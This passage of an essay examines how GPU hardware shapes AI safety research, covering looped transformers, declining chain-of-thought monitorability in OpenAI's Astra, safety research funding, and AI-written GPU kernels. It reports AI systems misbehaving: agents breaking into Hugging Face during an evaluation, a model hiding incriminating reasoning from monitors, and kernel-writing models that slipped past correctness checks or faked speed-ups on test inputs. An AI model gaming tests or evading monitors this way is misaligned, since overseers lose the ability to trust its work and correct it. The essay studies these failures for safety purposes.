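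That shift has begun. *13 Arguments* estimates that, until recently, companies used about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on everything after it. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply that the two were equal. Still, a model that first meets a hidden state after pre-training has to learn to use it from scratch, and the retraining could take more computation than it saves.

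### Experiments with hidden reasoning

Hao and colleagues at Meta used that approach in Coconut, which they described in 2024. They fine-tuned an ordinary pre-trained transformer to feed its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of a token, which kept pre-training parallel. *13 Arguments* calls the benchmark scores not very good and says nobody had scaled the method up to a large model.

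Huginn, a model built by Geiping and colleagues (2025), uses recurrence within each token's computation, running the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. It passes no additional state from token to token, so training can still process every position in a text at once. If a developer looped all 32 layers of the example model four times, the forward pass would take 128 sequential steps instead of 131,072. The penalty central to the *AI 2027* argument therefore hardly applies to looped transformers. Long chains of loops still make the backward pass computationally demanding and unstable, so Geiping and colleagues ran it through only the last few loops.

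The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* (2026) has the best overview of later looped models. Its author had Anthropic's Fable model summarise papers they had mostly not read, so the details deserve some caution.

| Model | Weights | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in tests |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion in one version | 4 |
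| Stabilised looped transformer (2026) | 318 million | up to 12 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion, of which 2 billion per token | 2 |

Without the stabilising changes, the model with 318 million weights got worse somewhere between 3 and 6 loops and collapsed at 9. Larger models have used fewer loops. Earlier work generally found that, at equal computation, multiplying the number of weights helps more than multiplying the number of loops by the same factor. Loopie's developers say they have overcome this, but with only two loops.

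Looping may even suit GPUs. A commenter on the post reads the Loopie paper as showing that a looped model computes about 30% faster than a model of the same effective size with separate layers, because it uses the chip's memory bandwidth better. If that's right, GPUs mildly encourage looping, even though they discourage another kind of hidden reasoning.

Looped states may also be easier to read than people assume. Two commenters who had worked with Huginn said they could translate its state after each loop into meaningful tokens. Another tried this on Ouro and found that for more than 95% of tokens, the prediction was the same after every loop. These are informal reports on small models, and the decoding recovers only single tokens, which reveal much less than a connected passage of reasoning.

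### Astra

Looping stopped being a purely academic matter in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, describes the reaction to a report in The Information that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

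OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps as GPT-4 between one written token and the next, and OpenAI could have achieved the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, so each token goes through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer model.

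But adding ordinary layers differs from adding loops, because each layer makes the whole of training slower and more expensive, and a developer can't add more once the model is finished. A developer can train a looped model mostly with few loops and increase the number later, as Geiping and colleagues did. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the idea further.

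Nobody knows how many loops would be too many for monitoring. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts a model as reasoning in neuralese if it can do more than 10,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without writing anything readable. One pass through Qwen3-235B, a 94-layer model from Alibaba, takes about 470 of these operations, so it would need about 21 loops to reach that threshold. Monitoring could suffer well before then. The LessWrong post on Astra cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of the tasks a model can do without a chain of thought. The exact figure is uncertain, and added loops probably help less than added layers.

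### How much of the reasoning is in the text?

A readable chain of thought can still leave out what influenced the model's answer. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, researchers added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

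This test may be too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The test's questions are also easy enough that a model can often answer them without writing out any steps, so the test is weak evidence about tasks that need long reasoning.

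More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check records in which another had broken the rules of a simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of these violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or a reason for the increase. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to accept a violation. In other published tests, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

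Readable chains of thought have been valuable in real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

### Monitorability fell in 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new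 Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

The evidence that Astra could escape its monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. The evidence therefore shows that monitoring has become a weaker check, but not that the model behaves worse.

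Pachocki said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports him. It studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Better pre-training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

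Some of this loss comes from developers choosing to save computation. Inc. Russia, reporting on the same study, describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so a developer serving millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger one.

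### Did the stack help, and for how long?

The stack probably helped safety here. Reliance on parallel training made models with a nonlinear hidden state between tokens very slow to train during the years when pre-training took nearly all the computation, and transformers, which lack such a state, had to write down any long chain of reasoning. But the text is readable because models learned from human writing, so GPUs weren't enough on their own. They may not have been necessary either, because unstable gradients and the lack of examples of hidden reasoning to imitate would have favoured written reasoning on other chips too. The stack's effect is therefore less clear here than in private training of LSTMs, where a change of software alone removed most of the slowdown.

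GPUs' contribution to keeping chain of thought readable looks fragile. Training on GPUs still discourages token-to-token recurrence in pre-training, but much less in reinforcement learning, and it hardly discourages looping over depth at all. Even with an unchanged architecture, stronger models will be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Habits learned from human text may last longer, though reinforcement learning can weaken those too. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Under either proposal, companies would make a deliberate effort to keep reasoning readable, since the hardware is unlikely to keep it that way.

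## Are safety methods that fit the stack poorly underexplored?

GPUs and standard software may have helped keep chains of thought readable, but they also make weight-sparse networks inefficient to train and per-example gradients awkward to compute. Saying that researchers neglect safety methods that use either because of the hardware combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: the methods get little effort, poor fit is the reason, and they deserve more effort.

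Counting papers, people or money can show whether a method gets little effort. Showing that poor fit is the reason requires checking whether similar methods that fit well get more attention, and whether effort rises after someone makes the method cheaper. A method is underexplored if it deserves more effort, which depends on what further work would probably achieve compared with spending the same money elsewhere.

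### Counts of safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on technical work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew their categories from existing research agendas and expert advice, then put each paper in the single best-fitting category, based on its title and abstract. They didn't ask how well each approach suits GPUs, so the last column below is inferred from their descriptions.

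| Approach | Papers | What researchers mostly work on |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | training ordinary language models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | the internals of trained models |
| Robustness | 10 | worst-case behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | tests for dangerous abilities |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | behaviour of AI agents, and some theory |
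| Honest AI | 3 | outputs and internals of trained models |
| Safety by design | 2 | replacements for deep learning |
| Unlearning | 2 | removing knowledge from trained models |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | models made to misbehave for study |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | interactions between AI systems |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | safeguards around possibly misaligned models |

The count's categories don't sort methods by how well they fit the stack. Safety by design, which looks like the category for methods that fit badly, had only two papers, or 3%. It covers AI with formal proofs of safety, emulation of the human brain, and agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Mathematical work on agent foundations needs no GPU, so poor fit can't be what holds it back. Weight-sparse training would probably count as mechanistic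 interpretability, the second-largest category, and differentially private training would probably fall outside the count because it mainly protects individuals' data.

The other small categories count more strongly against the hardware explanation. Seven approaches had three papers or fewer, and six of these can mostly use ordinary trained models. Putting safeguards around a language model or letting two of them interact doesn't require a new kernel, yet the companies had published nothing in scope on either. Approaches that fit the stack well often had low counts too, so a low count is weak evidence of poor fit.

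Counting papers is also an imperfect way to measure effort. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can publish interpretability research fairly safely, whereas publishing some robustness work could help attackers. The count leaves out universities, where much of the verification work is done. The figures are now two years old, so they may not reflect current work.

### What funders have asked for

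A more recent funding call, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), announced plans to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, marked its favourite areas with a star and others with a dagger. It said it would have a high bar for the dagger areas and encouraged applicants considering more than one area to avoid them.

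A large funder marked "More transparent architectures" with a dagger and "Applications of white-box techniques" with a star. The first area covers designing models from the start to be easier to interpret, including attempts to eliminate superposition. The second covers using the internals of existing models for practical purposes. This is direct evidence that the funder preferred work on existing models to work on new kinds.

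Poor fit is only part of the reasoning in the call. Coefficient Giving describes a trade-off in which an architecture close to the leading language models is more likely to yield insights that transfer and to become competitive, while a more distant one could be much easier to interpret. It was willing to fund projects at many points along that range, and saw value in transparent models that only serve as stand-ins for more capable ones. It objected to the cost of one idea, replacing parts of a network with plain-language questions that another language model answers, because such models would probably be too expensive to train as currently envisioned.

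The call also required applicants to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights. One B200 at peak speed could train an ordinary model of that size on a trillion tokens in about two days, by the rule of 6 operations per weight per token. If a weight-sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, 32 of these chips could train it in one to ten weeks. A funded group could afford that, so training costs don't explain why few people would try at the minimum size. They matter more for anyone who wants to scale the idea up.

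Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, accepted only projects that work with deep learning systems. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* focuses on work that researchers can do today and that AI developers will find useful for making their future systems safe. Both are reasonable ways to choose projects, but they steer people towards the systems that companies already build.

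Work can fit the stack well and still be commercially neglected. Under "externalizing reasoning" in the 2025 call, Coefficient Giving asked for small language models that are very weak without a written chain of thought and much stronger with one. It required applicants to go further in this direction than companies already had reason to. The proposal fits the stack because it makes use of the transformer's limits on hidden reasoning.

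### What happens after a cost falls

If poor fit suppresses research on a method, that research should grow once the fit improves. Verification is the obvious place to check, because its best tools now run on GPUs. Vibecheck took only two months to write, which suggests that the field has become easy to enter, but this doesn't show that GPUs attracted more researchers.

A better test would be to count verification papers per year before and after the move to GPUs, and compare the trend with that of a neighbouring subject that ran well on GPUs all along, such as training networks to resist attacks. Without that comparison, a rise would mean little, since machine learning as a whole was growing quickly then. A faster verifier might also attract researchers because it proves more, and it would be hard to separate the effect of better results from that of shorter run times.

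The history of private training suggests that new research became possible as the work required less computation. Better compilation came in 2020, ghost clipping for language models in 2021 and Google's VaultGemma in 2025. Weight-sparse networks are a smaller example. Gao and colleagues did the compute-intensive training, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could test individual weights in the finished model. Neither case shows how much more research there would have been if the compute requirements had fallen earlier.

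Capsule networks, by contrast, didn't spread after a compiler made them faster.

### The case for following the stack

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the best-known argument for working on the kind of AI that companies already build. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He calls AGI "prosaic" if it comes from known methods without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. His argument has four steps:

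1. Developers might build prosaic AGI.
2. Nobody currently knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue what people want.
3. Building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone something that makes alignment easier, so waiting may not help.
4. Researchers already have the relevant methods in front of them, so they can start now.

The argument holds if there is a fair chance that AGI will be prosaic, because researchers can study that case most concretely and may have little time to do so later. The most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, which makes the argument's first step more plausible than when Christiano proposed it.

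He also wants aligned AI to be competitive with unaligned AI. The less competitive it is, the more pressure everyone is under to abandon it and accept the risks of unaligned AI. If a safe model costs a hundred times as much to run, a company that uses it loses customers to companies that don't, and the safety method protects few people. A linear probe, by contrast, adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model. Sutton's bitter lesson, that methods that exploit computation tend to win, suggests that the cost gap won't close by itself.

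Lastly, a method has to work on the systems people use. Even a flawless proof about a network with 300 ReLUs does not apply to a chatbot. Researchers who study deployed systems also get quick feedback, because they can see whether a probe misses real attacks and then improve it.

These arguments are strongest for methods that would replace the models companies sell. They are weaker for a transparent model that researchers only study, which is the purpose Gao proposed for weight-sparse networks, because nobody has to sell it. Such a model can be much more expensive than ordinary ones, as long as it is similar enough for findings about it to carry over to them.

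In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and expects most research programmes to fall short. A secure method keeps working when an adversary is trying to break it. The probes tested on Gemini take very little compute but miss many disguised attacks, so they do much better on competitiveness than on security. Formal verification has roughly the opposite strengths. A method can therefore run fast and still fall short of Christiano's requirements.

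Researchers also disagree about whether safe AI has to compete with other AI. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* contrasts his view with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was more willing to settle for AI with very narrow abilities. A slow but safe design might be enough if a careful group could accomplish something decisive with a limited system, or if governments restricted the dangerous alternatives, but probably not if developers are in an open race.

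### When the substrate changes

The main reply is that following the stack lets companies set the safety research agenda. Companies choose architectures for speed, cost and ability, and safety researchers have to adapt. If companies later switch architectures, some of the research may no longer apply.

Critics who make this argument use "substrate" to mean whatever a system runs on that its users normally don't have to think about. They borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does, the method it uses, and the parts that carry out that method. A cash register adds numbers, using a method such as base-10 arithmetic and parts such as gears. A language model predicts the next token, using attention and feed-forward layers that run on GPUs. They count both the method and the parts as substrate.

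How well a safety method survives a change depends on which of these levels it relies on. A monitor that checks only a model's actions can be used whether or not the model has attention layers, but tracing attention heads requires them. Seet and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability techniques depend on the architecture and don't carry over between different types of model.

State-space models are a mild test of whether tools built for transformers carry over to another architecture. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that the computation in Mamba, a state-space model, is equivalent to an implicit form of attention. Even with this similarity, the tools had to be altered before they worked on Mamba, so researchers could reuse only part of their earlier work. More could be lost with an architecture less like the transformer, but this case gives little idea how much.

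The substrate can also change without any new chip or architecture. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect planning in a model's activations, and a company then puts the same model into an agent program that keeps its plans in an external file. The plans may no longer appear in the activations in the form the probe learned to detect.

This argument supports safety methods that rely on little about the systems they check, but not every method that fits the stack badly. Circuits from a weight-sparse transformer are useful for deployed systems only if they transfer to dense transformers, and a method designed for analogue chips would be useless if nobody built them. These methods also depend on a particular substrate, and companies aren't using it. Probes at least work today, and retraining one for a new model takes little compute.

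Seet and colleagues accept much of the commercial argument. They write that it would be naive to expect the industry to give up performance for interpretability alone, so they look for hardware that would also save energy. As an example of interpretable methods still in use outside the stack, they cite combinations of many decision trees, which generally outperform deep networks on tables of data such as spreadsheets. These methods are used there because they work better, not just because they are easier to interpret, but they don't help with language models.

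### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI tried to avoid the stack almost entirely. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for good solutions, as an alternative to gradient descent. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that the aim was to make systems built on these foundations transparent and easier to align from the beginning. MIRI also wanted to work out parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and to experiment with some alignment problems in software.

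Soares said the new foundations had to be broadly applicable, like gradient descent, but didn't have to beat modern machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. He admitted that the algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". He wanted them to bring "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

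The programme fitted standard software badly too. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians but rarely used for neural networks. It also kept most of the technical work secret, so outsiders couldn't check its results, build on them or find out what a better implementation would achieve.

By the end of 2020 the project had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him as unsure whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He added that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. He didn't list hardware as a possible cause. Some staff still had hope for the underlying theory, and a few stayed to try to rescue the project.

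There is no sign that MIRI had a promising algorithm that ran too slowly, though better tools might have sped up the work, and "poor implementation" could include software problems. Money wasn't obviously the constraint either, since this was MIRI's largest research focus and MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million in total in 2020. Secrecy makes the case hard to learn from, because outsiders can't judge whether the ideas deserved another attempt.

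MIRI later moved away from its older work on agent foundations as well. According to Delaney and colleagues, MIRI had become more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Agent foundations work relied even less on computers, so time and difficulty explain its decline better than a poor fit with the stack does.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a larger attempt with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings, such as running an energy grid, with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only after checking a proof that the action met an agreed specification. ARIA hoped the demonstration would build support for making such checks a condition of deploying powerful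 AI.

ARIA had set aside £18 million of this for a non-profit to develop the machine learning part. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition for that money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. He added that the programme would more likely than not have selected no team.

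*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also gives a political reason for the change, which is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers soon had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA says Dalrymple is staying on as a technical adviser.

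According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now takes applications from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system to look for weaknesses. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software was part of ARIA's stated obstacle, but hardware again was not. Ammann writes that today's proof tools were designed for people, not for many AI agents working in parallel. A checker that handles proofs one at a time would slow these agents down, so the plan calls for a parallel one. This resembles a software lottery, and ARIA is funding work to change the outcome.

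The new plan also depends more on the stack than the old one. Instead of funding its own machine learning, ARIA expects commercial models to write the proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. Ammann expects this to help most where proofs have been too laborious, such as for large programs.

This is an unusually clear example of effort going to a method because it is expected to get easier. ARIA put more money into proof tools because it expected AI agents to reduce the work of producing proofs. But most of its current work aims to prove things about software and infrastructure. A firewall that was proven secure would limit what a dangerous AI could do to a network, but the proof wouldn't show anything about the AI itself.

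The programme's size also complicates the claim that these methods are neglected, and a count of company papers alone would miss it. Its £59 million is more than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned for all 21 areas of its 2025 funding call, although ARIA is spreading the money over about three and a half years.

### Other explanations for low effort

Weak results are a good reason to leave a method alone, and they clearly played a part in MIRI's case, but they explain less about which methods get attention elsewhere. Coefficient Giving lists serious problems with sparse autoencoders, and cites a test in which steering a model with their features did no better than careful prompting. Yet in the same call for research, it asks for more work on finding features, and Google trained autoencoders for two generations of models. Researchers may have persisted despite disappointing results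 because autoencoders fit the stack well, and also because a complete list of a model's concepts would be so valuable.

The lack of a way to deploy some methods explains more of the companies' priorities. Training on human feedback, which makes a model more helpful and less likely to offend, accounted for 39% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues expect safety by design to do little to make products more useful in the near future. But usefulness doesn't fully explain the companies' priorities. Delaney and colleagues think more honest AI would be very useful to customers, yet the companies had published only three papers on it.

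A safety method may have no route to deployment because it fits the stack poorly, as when a model costs too much to serve. The reason can also be unrelated to hardware, as when nobody can express as a formula the property that a verifier should prove.

A shortage of trained people matters most for the mathematical approaches. Soares wrote that MIRI's earlier work had needed "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that one attraction of the 2017 programme was that good engineers could contribute. Teams applying to ARIA now need expertise in security, formal proof and AI, and the agency runs a service to help applicants find partners. Some of this shortage may come from the stack, since students learn the tools that employers use, as they once learned LISP and Prolog, but new chips wouldn't increase the number of trained logicians.

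A method also fits the stack poorly when it has no trained model to start from, and this probably discourages more people than slow arithmetic does. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and leads easily to papers. A student can download a model and have a result within weeks. Someone with a new architecture has to train a model and show that it is competent before finding out whether it is easier to understand, which is slow even when the computing is affordable.

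### When more effort would be worthwhile

Even a method that poor fit has clearly held back may not deserve more money. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that n papers on an approach are worth w ln n in total, where w measures how promising the approach is. Each new paper then adds less than the one before, and the next one is worth about w/n. If a paper costs c, the value per pound is

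w / (nc).

The counts are 2 papers for safety by design and 31 for human feedback. If papers cost the same in both fields, the next pound does more good in safety by design as long as that field is more than 2/31 (about 6%) as promising as human feedback. If each safety by design paper costs 15.5 times as much, the field has to be more promising than human feedback, and at 100 times the cost it has to be more than six times as promising.

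The case for studying methods that fit the stack poorly is strongest for small experiments. Salaries are a large part of a small project's cost, so even a hundredfold increase in a small computing bill may not make the project much more expensive. For large models, computing is most of the cost, so the total rises almost in proportion to the computing bill. Weight-sparse networks with tens of millions of nonzero weights could therefore deserve more attention than they get, but a sparse rival to a leading commercial model would not be worth its price.

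The assumption that returns fall steadily could be wrong, though. Some approaches may produce nothing useful until a group has spent years on them or trained a fairly large model, in which case a little extra money achieves nothing. MIRI's experience is a warning, since a dedicated team worked for several years without producing a result that its leaders thought worth continuing. Delaney and colleagues also caution that low counts alone can't identify good funding opportunities, because they don't measure how likely an approach is to work. For most methods that fit the stack poorly, people disagree about that likelihood more than anything else.

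## What would make such methods cheaper to try?

When people disagree about how promising a method is, the surest way to find out is to try it, and they are more likely to try it if it is cheap. Hooker ended her 2020 essay by arguing that, to avoid future hardware lotteries, the field has to make it cheaper and quicker to explore combinations of hardware, software and algorithms.

Hooker expected hardware to stay expensive. She estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and she put the cost of a factory at $7 billion in 2017. In 2025, Yazdanbakhsh still estimated two to three years for a chip, not counting the time its software needs to mature. At Hooker's prices, one chip would have cost between 0.75 and 2 times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas of its 2025 call for safety research.

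Users can rearrange the circuits of reconfigurable chips after manufacture, which avoids the cost of making new silicon. But Hooker called programming these chips painful and slow. For designs with no immediate customer, she wanted sustained funding from public and private sources. She cited programmes of $1.5 billion in the US and $47 billion in China, but warned that even these might be too little, because hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

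Her software proposals were more modest. She wanted specialised programming languages that work on several kinds of chip, programs that tune themselves to the chip, and better profiling tools, which show researchers how their algorithms use the hardware. She cautioned that languages and self-tuning programs that work well leave researchers knowing even less about the hardware.

### A fast kernel from a few lines of code

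Triton is the kind of language Hooker had in mind. A programmer writes Python-like code that operates on tiles of a matrix, and the compiler does much of the work of managing memory and dividing the computation across the chip. PyTorch's compiler produces Triton code when it fuses operations. But writing a fast Triton kernel still takes skill, and general compilers optimize attention poorly.

FlashAttention is fast partly because its developers tuned it for a few popular kinds of attention. A researcher who wants a different kind may have to fall back on much slower code. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, call this a software lottery. They noticed that most variants change only the attention scores, just before softmax, so they built a tool, FlexAttention, in which the researcher describes only that change. Suppose each token should attend only to itself and the 1,024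 tokens before it. If q and k are the positions of two tokens, the researcher writes a function that returns true when

0 ≤ q − k ≤ 1,024.

The compiler inserts this rule into a fast kernel that Dong and colleagues wrote by hand, and works out the backward pass automatically.

It also avoids unnecessary computation. The program divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 by 128 and works out beforehand which blocks the rule excludes completely. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the table has 268 million scores but only 16,384 blocks. With the rule above, at most 9 of the 128 blocks in each row contain anything to compute, and the kernel skips the rest.

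In its developers' own tests on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU, FlexAttention ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of the hand-written FlashAttention-2 on variants that FlashAttention-2 supports. On variants that FlashAttention-2 lacks, it was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention with the rule stored as a full table. A researcher with an unusual variant therefore loses perhaps a third of the speed at worst, instead of more than four fifths.

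FlexAttention works because all these variants keep the same two large matrix products, and because its developers correctly guessed where other researchers would want to experiment. It doesn't help with capsule routing or with weight matrices that have scattered zeros. It also doesn't store the attention weights, so anyone who wants to read them has to recompute them.

### Kernels written by AI

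For an operation that no such tool covers, somebody has to write a kernel. This can take a long time even when demand is high. FlashAttention, for example, appeared five years after the transformer. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write kernels for 250 PyTorch programs, ranging from single operations to whole networks. On their first attempt, the best models of early 2025 wrote a correct kernel that ran faster than PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. When the models could see error messages and timings and try again, the best success rates on the three levels of difficulty rose from 12% to 43%, from 36% to 72%, and from 12% to 18%.

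Ouyang and colleagues suspect that models struggled with CUDA because they had seen so little of it: CUDA makes up 0.073% of one popular collection of training code. If so, AI coding models face a software lottery too, and will help least with the tools that are rarest in their training data.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) addressed the same question in the same month. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, removed weak tasks from KernelBench, added 14 tasks based on newer models, and let its agent use much more computation. According to the summary *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, the agent's kernels averaged 1.81 times the baseline speed and cost about $20 per task. A small research group could easily afford that, and a human specialist would charge far more.

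The newest results are much stronger. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 350 turns to write, test and time kernels for each of 26 tasks on B200 GPUs. In a separate run, the agents also received notes on how an expert had designed a kernel for the task, but not the expert's code. The table shows the average speed of the kernels written by the three models that solved every task, as a share of the expert kernels' speed.

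| Model | Without the expert's notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |

By October 2026, the best model was writing faster kernels than experts had, without their help. The expert kernels came from widely used libraries, which probably have to handle more cases than the benchmark covers, so the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage. The tasks were also mainstream, such as attention and mixture-of-experts layers. An agent may do worse on an operation that hardly anyone has written about.

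The notes helped most when they explained the mathematics. One task comes from Muon, a training algorithm that transforms a large rectangular matrix in five steps. The obvious code does ten multiplications involving that matrix. The expert's notes explain how to do most of the computation on a smaller square matrix, so that only four of those multiplications remain. The gradient-length formula that made private training practical was a similar rewrite. A neglected safety method may therefore mainly lack someone who can find the right formula, since an agent can increasingly write the code.

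Agents are also weaker when a job involves several GPUs. Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs, reports that the best model it tested solved under a third of 87 such problems, though a few of the generated kernels beat anything publicly available.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Some of these kernels are fast because they skip the computation. In February 2025 Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could make operations 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The company then admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the testing program used memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

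An incorrect kernel can also pass a check that works as designed. KernelBench tested kernels on five random inputs, and its standard random numbers all lay between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the test and was scored as 374 times faster than PyTorch, but given −0.7 it would return −0.7 instead of 0.

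*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught this by also testing each kernel on inputs that were tripled, divided by 100 or made negative. It also corrected an unfair comparison in the original benchmark, which timed PyTorch with the tensor cores switched off for 32-bit matrix products. With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The fairer timing affected about twice as many problems as the extra tests did.

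This is consistent with the D2K-Bench results. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five separate attempts at a problem without letting it test or improve its code, and they didn't test GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, GPT-5.5's code averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of 16-bit operations, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default.

A wrong kernel is especially dangerous in a safety method because the error may go unnoticed. If a kernel for private training sometimes failed to clip a gradient, the model would train normally, perhaps even better, but the privacy guarantee would no longer hold. If a verifier's kernel computed upper bounds slightly too low, the verifier would prove more properties, some of them false. Anyone using AI-written kernels this way should compare them with slow, simple code on small networks and many kinds of input. This is easy for private training,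 since a small model's per-example gradients fit in memory and a program can measure their lengths directly.

### Chips that skip zeros and chips built for transformers

Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or kernels would correct the bias against unstructured sparsity. This has mostly not happened on NVIDIA's GPUs, and skipping scattered zeros helps even less on the B200 than on the H100.

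Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, says its cores can skip zeros wherever they occur. But a vendor can choose workloads that suit its product. A convincing test would have an outside group run the same weight-sparse transformer on a Cerebras machine and a GPU, then compare time and price.

Even skipping every multiplication by zero would make the matrix products in training at most three times as fast, because one of the three products stays dense. A sparse network that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one would therefore still need roughly 33 to 330 times as much, unless someone also changed the training algorithm.

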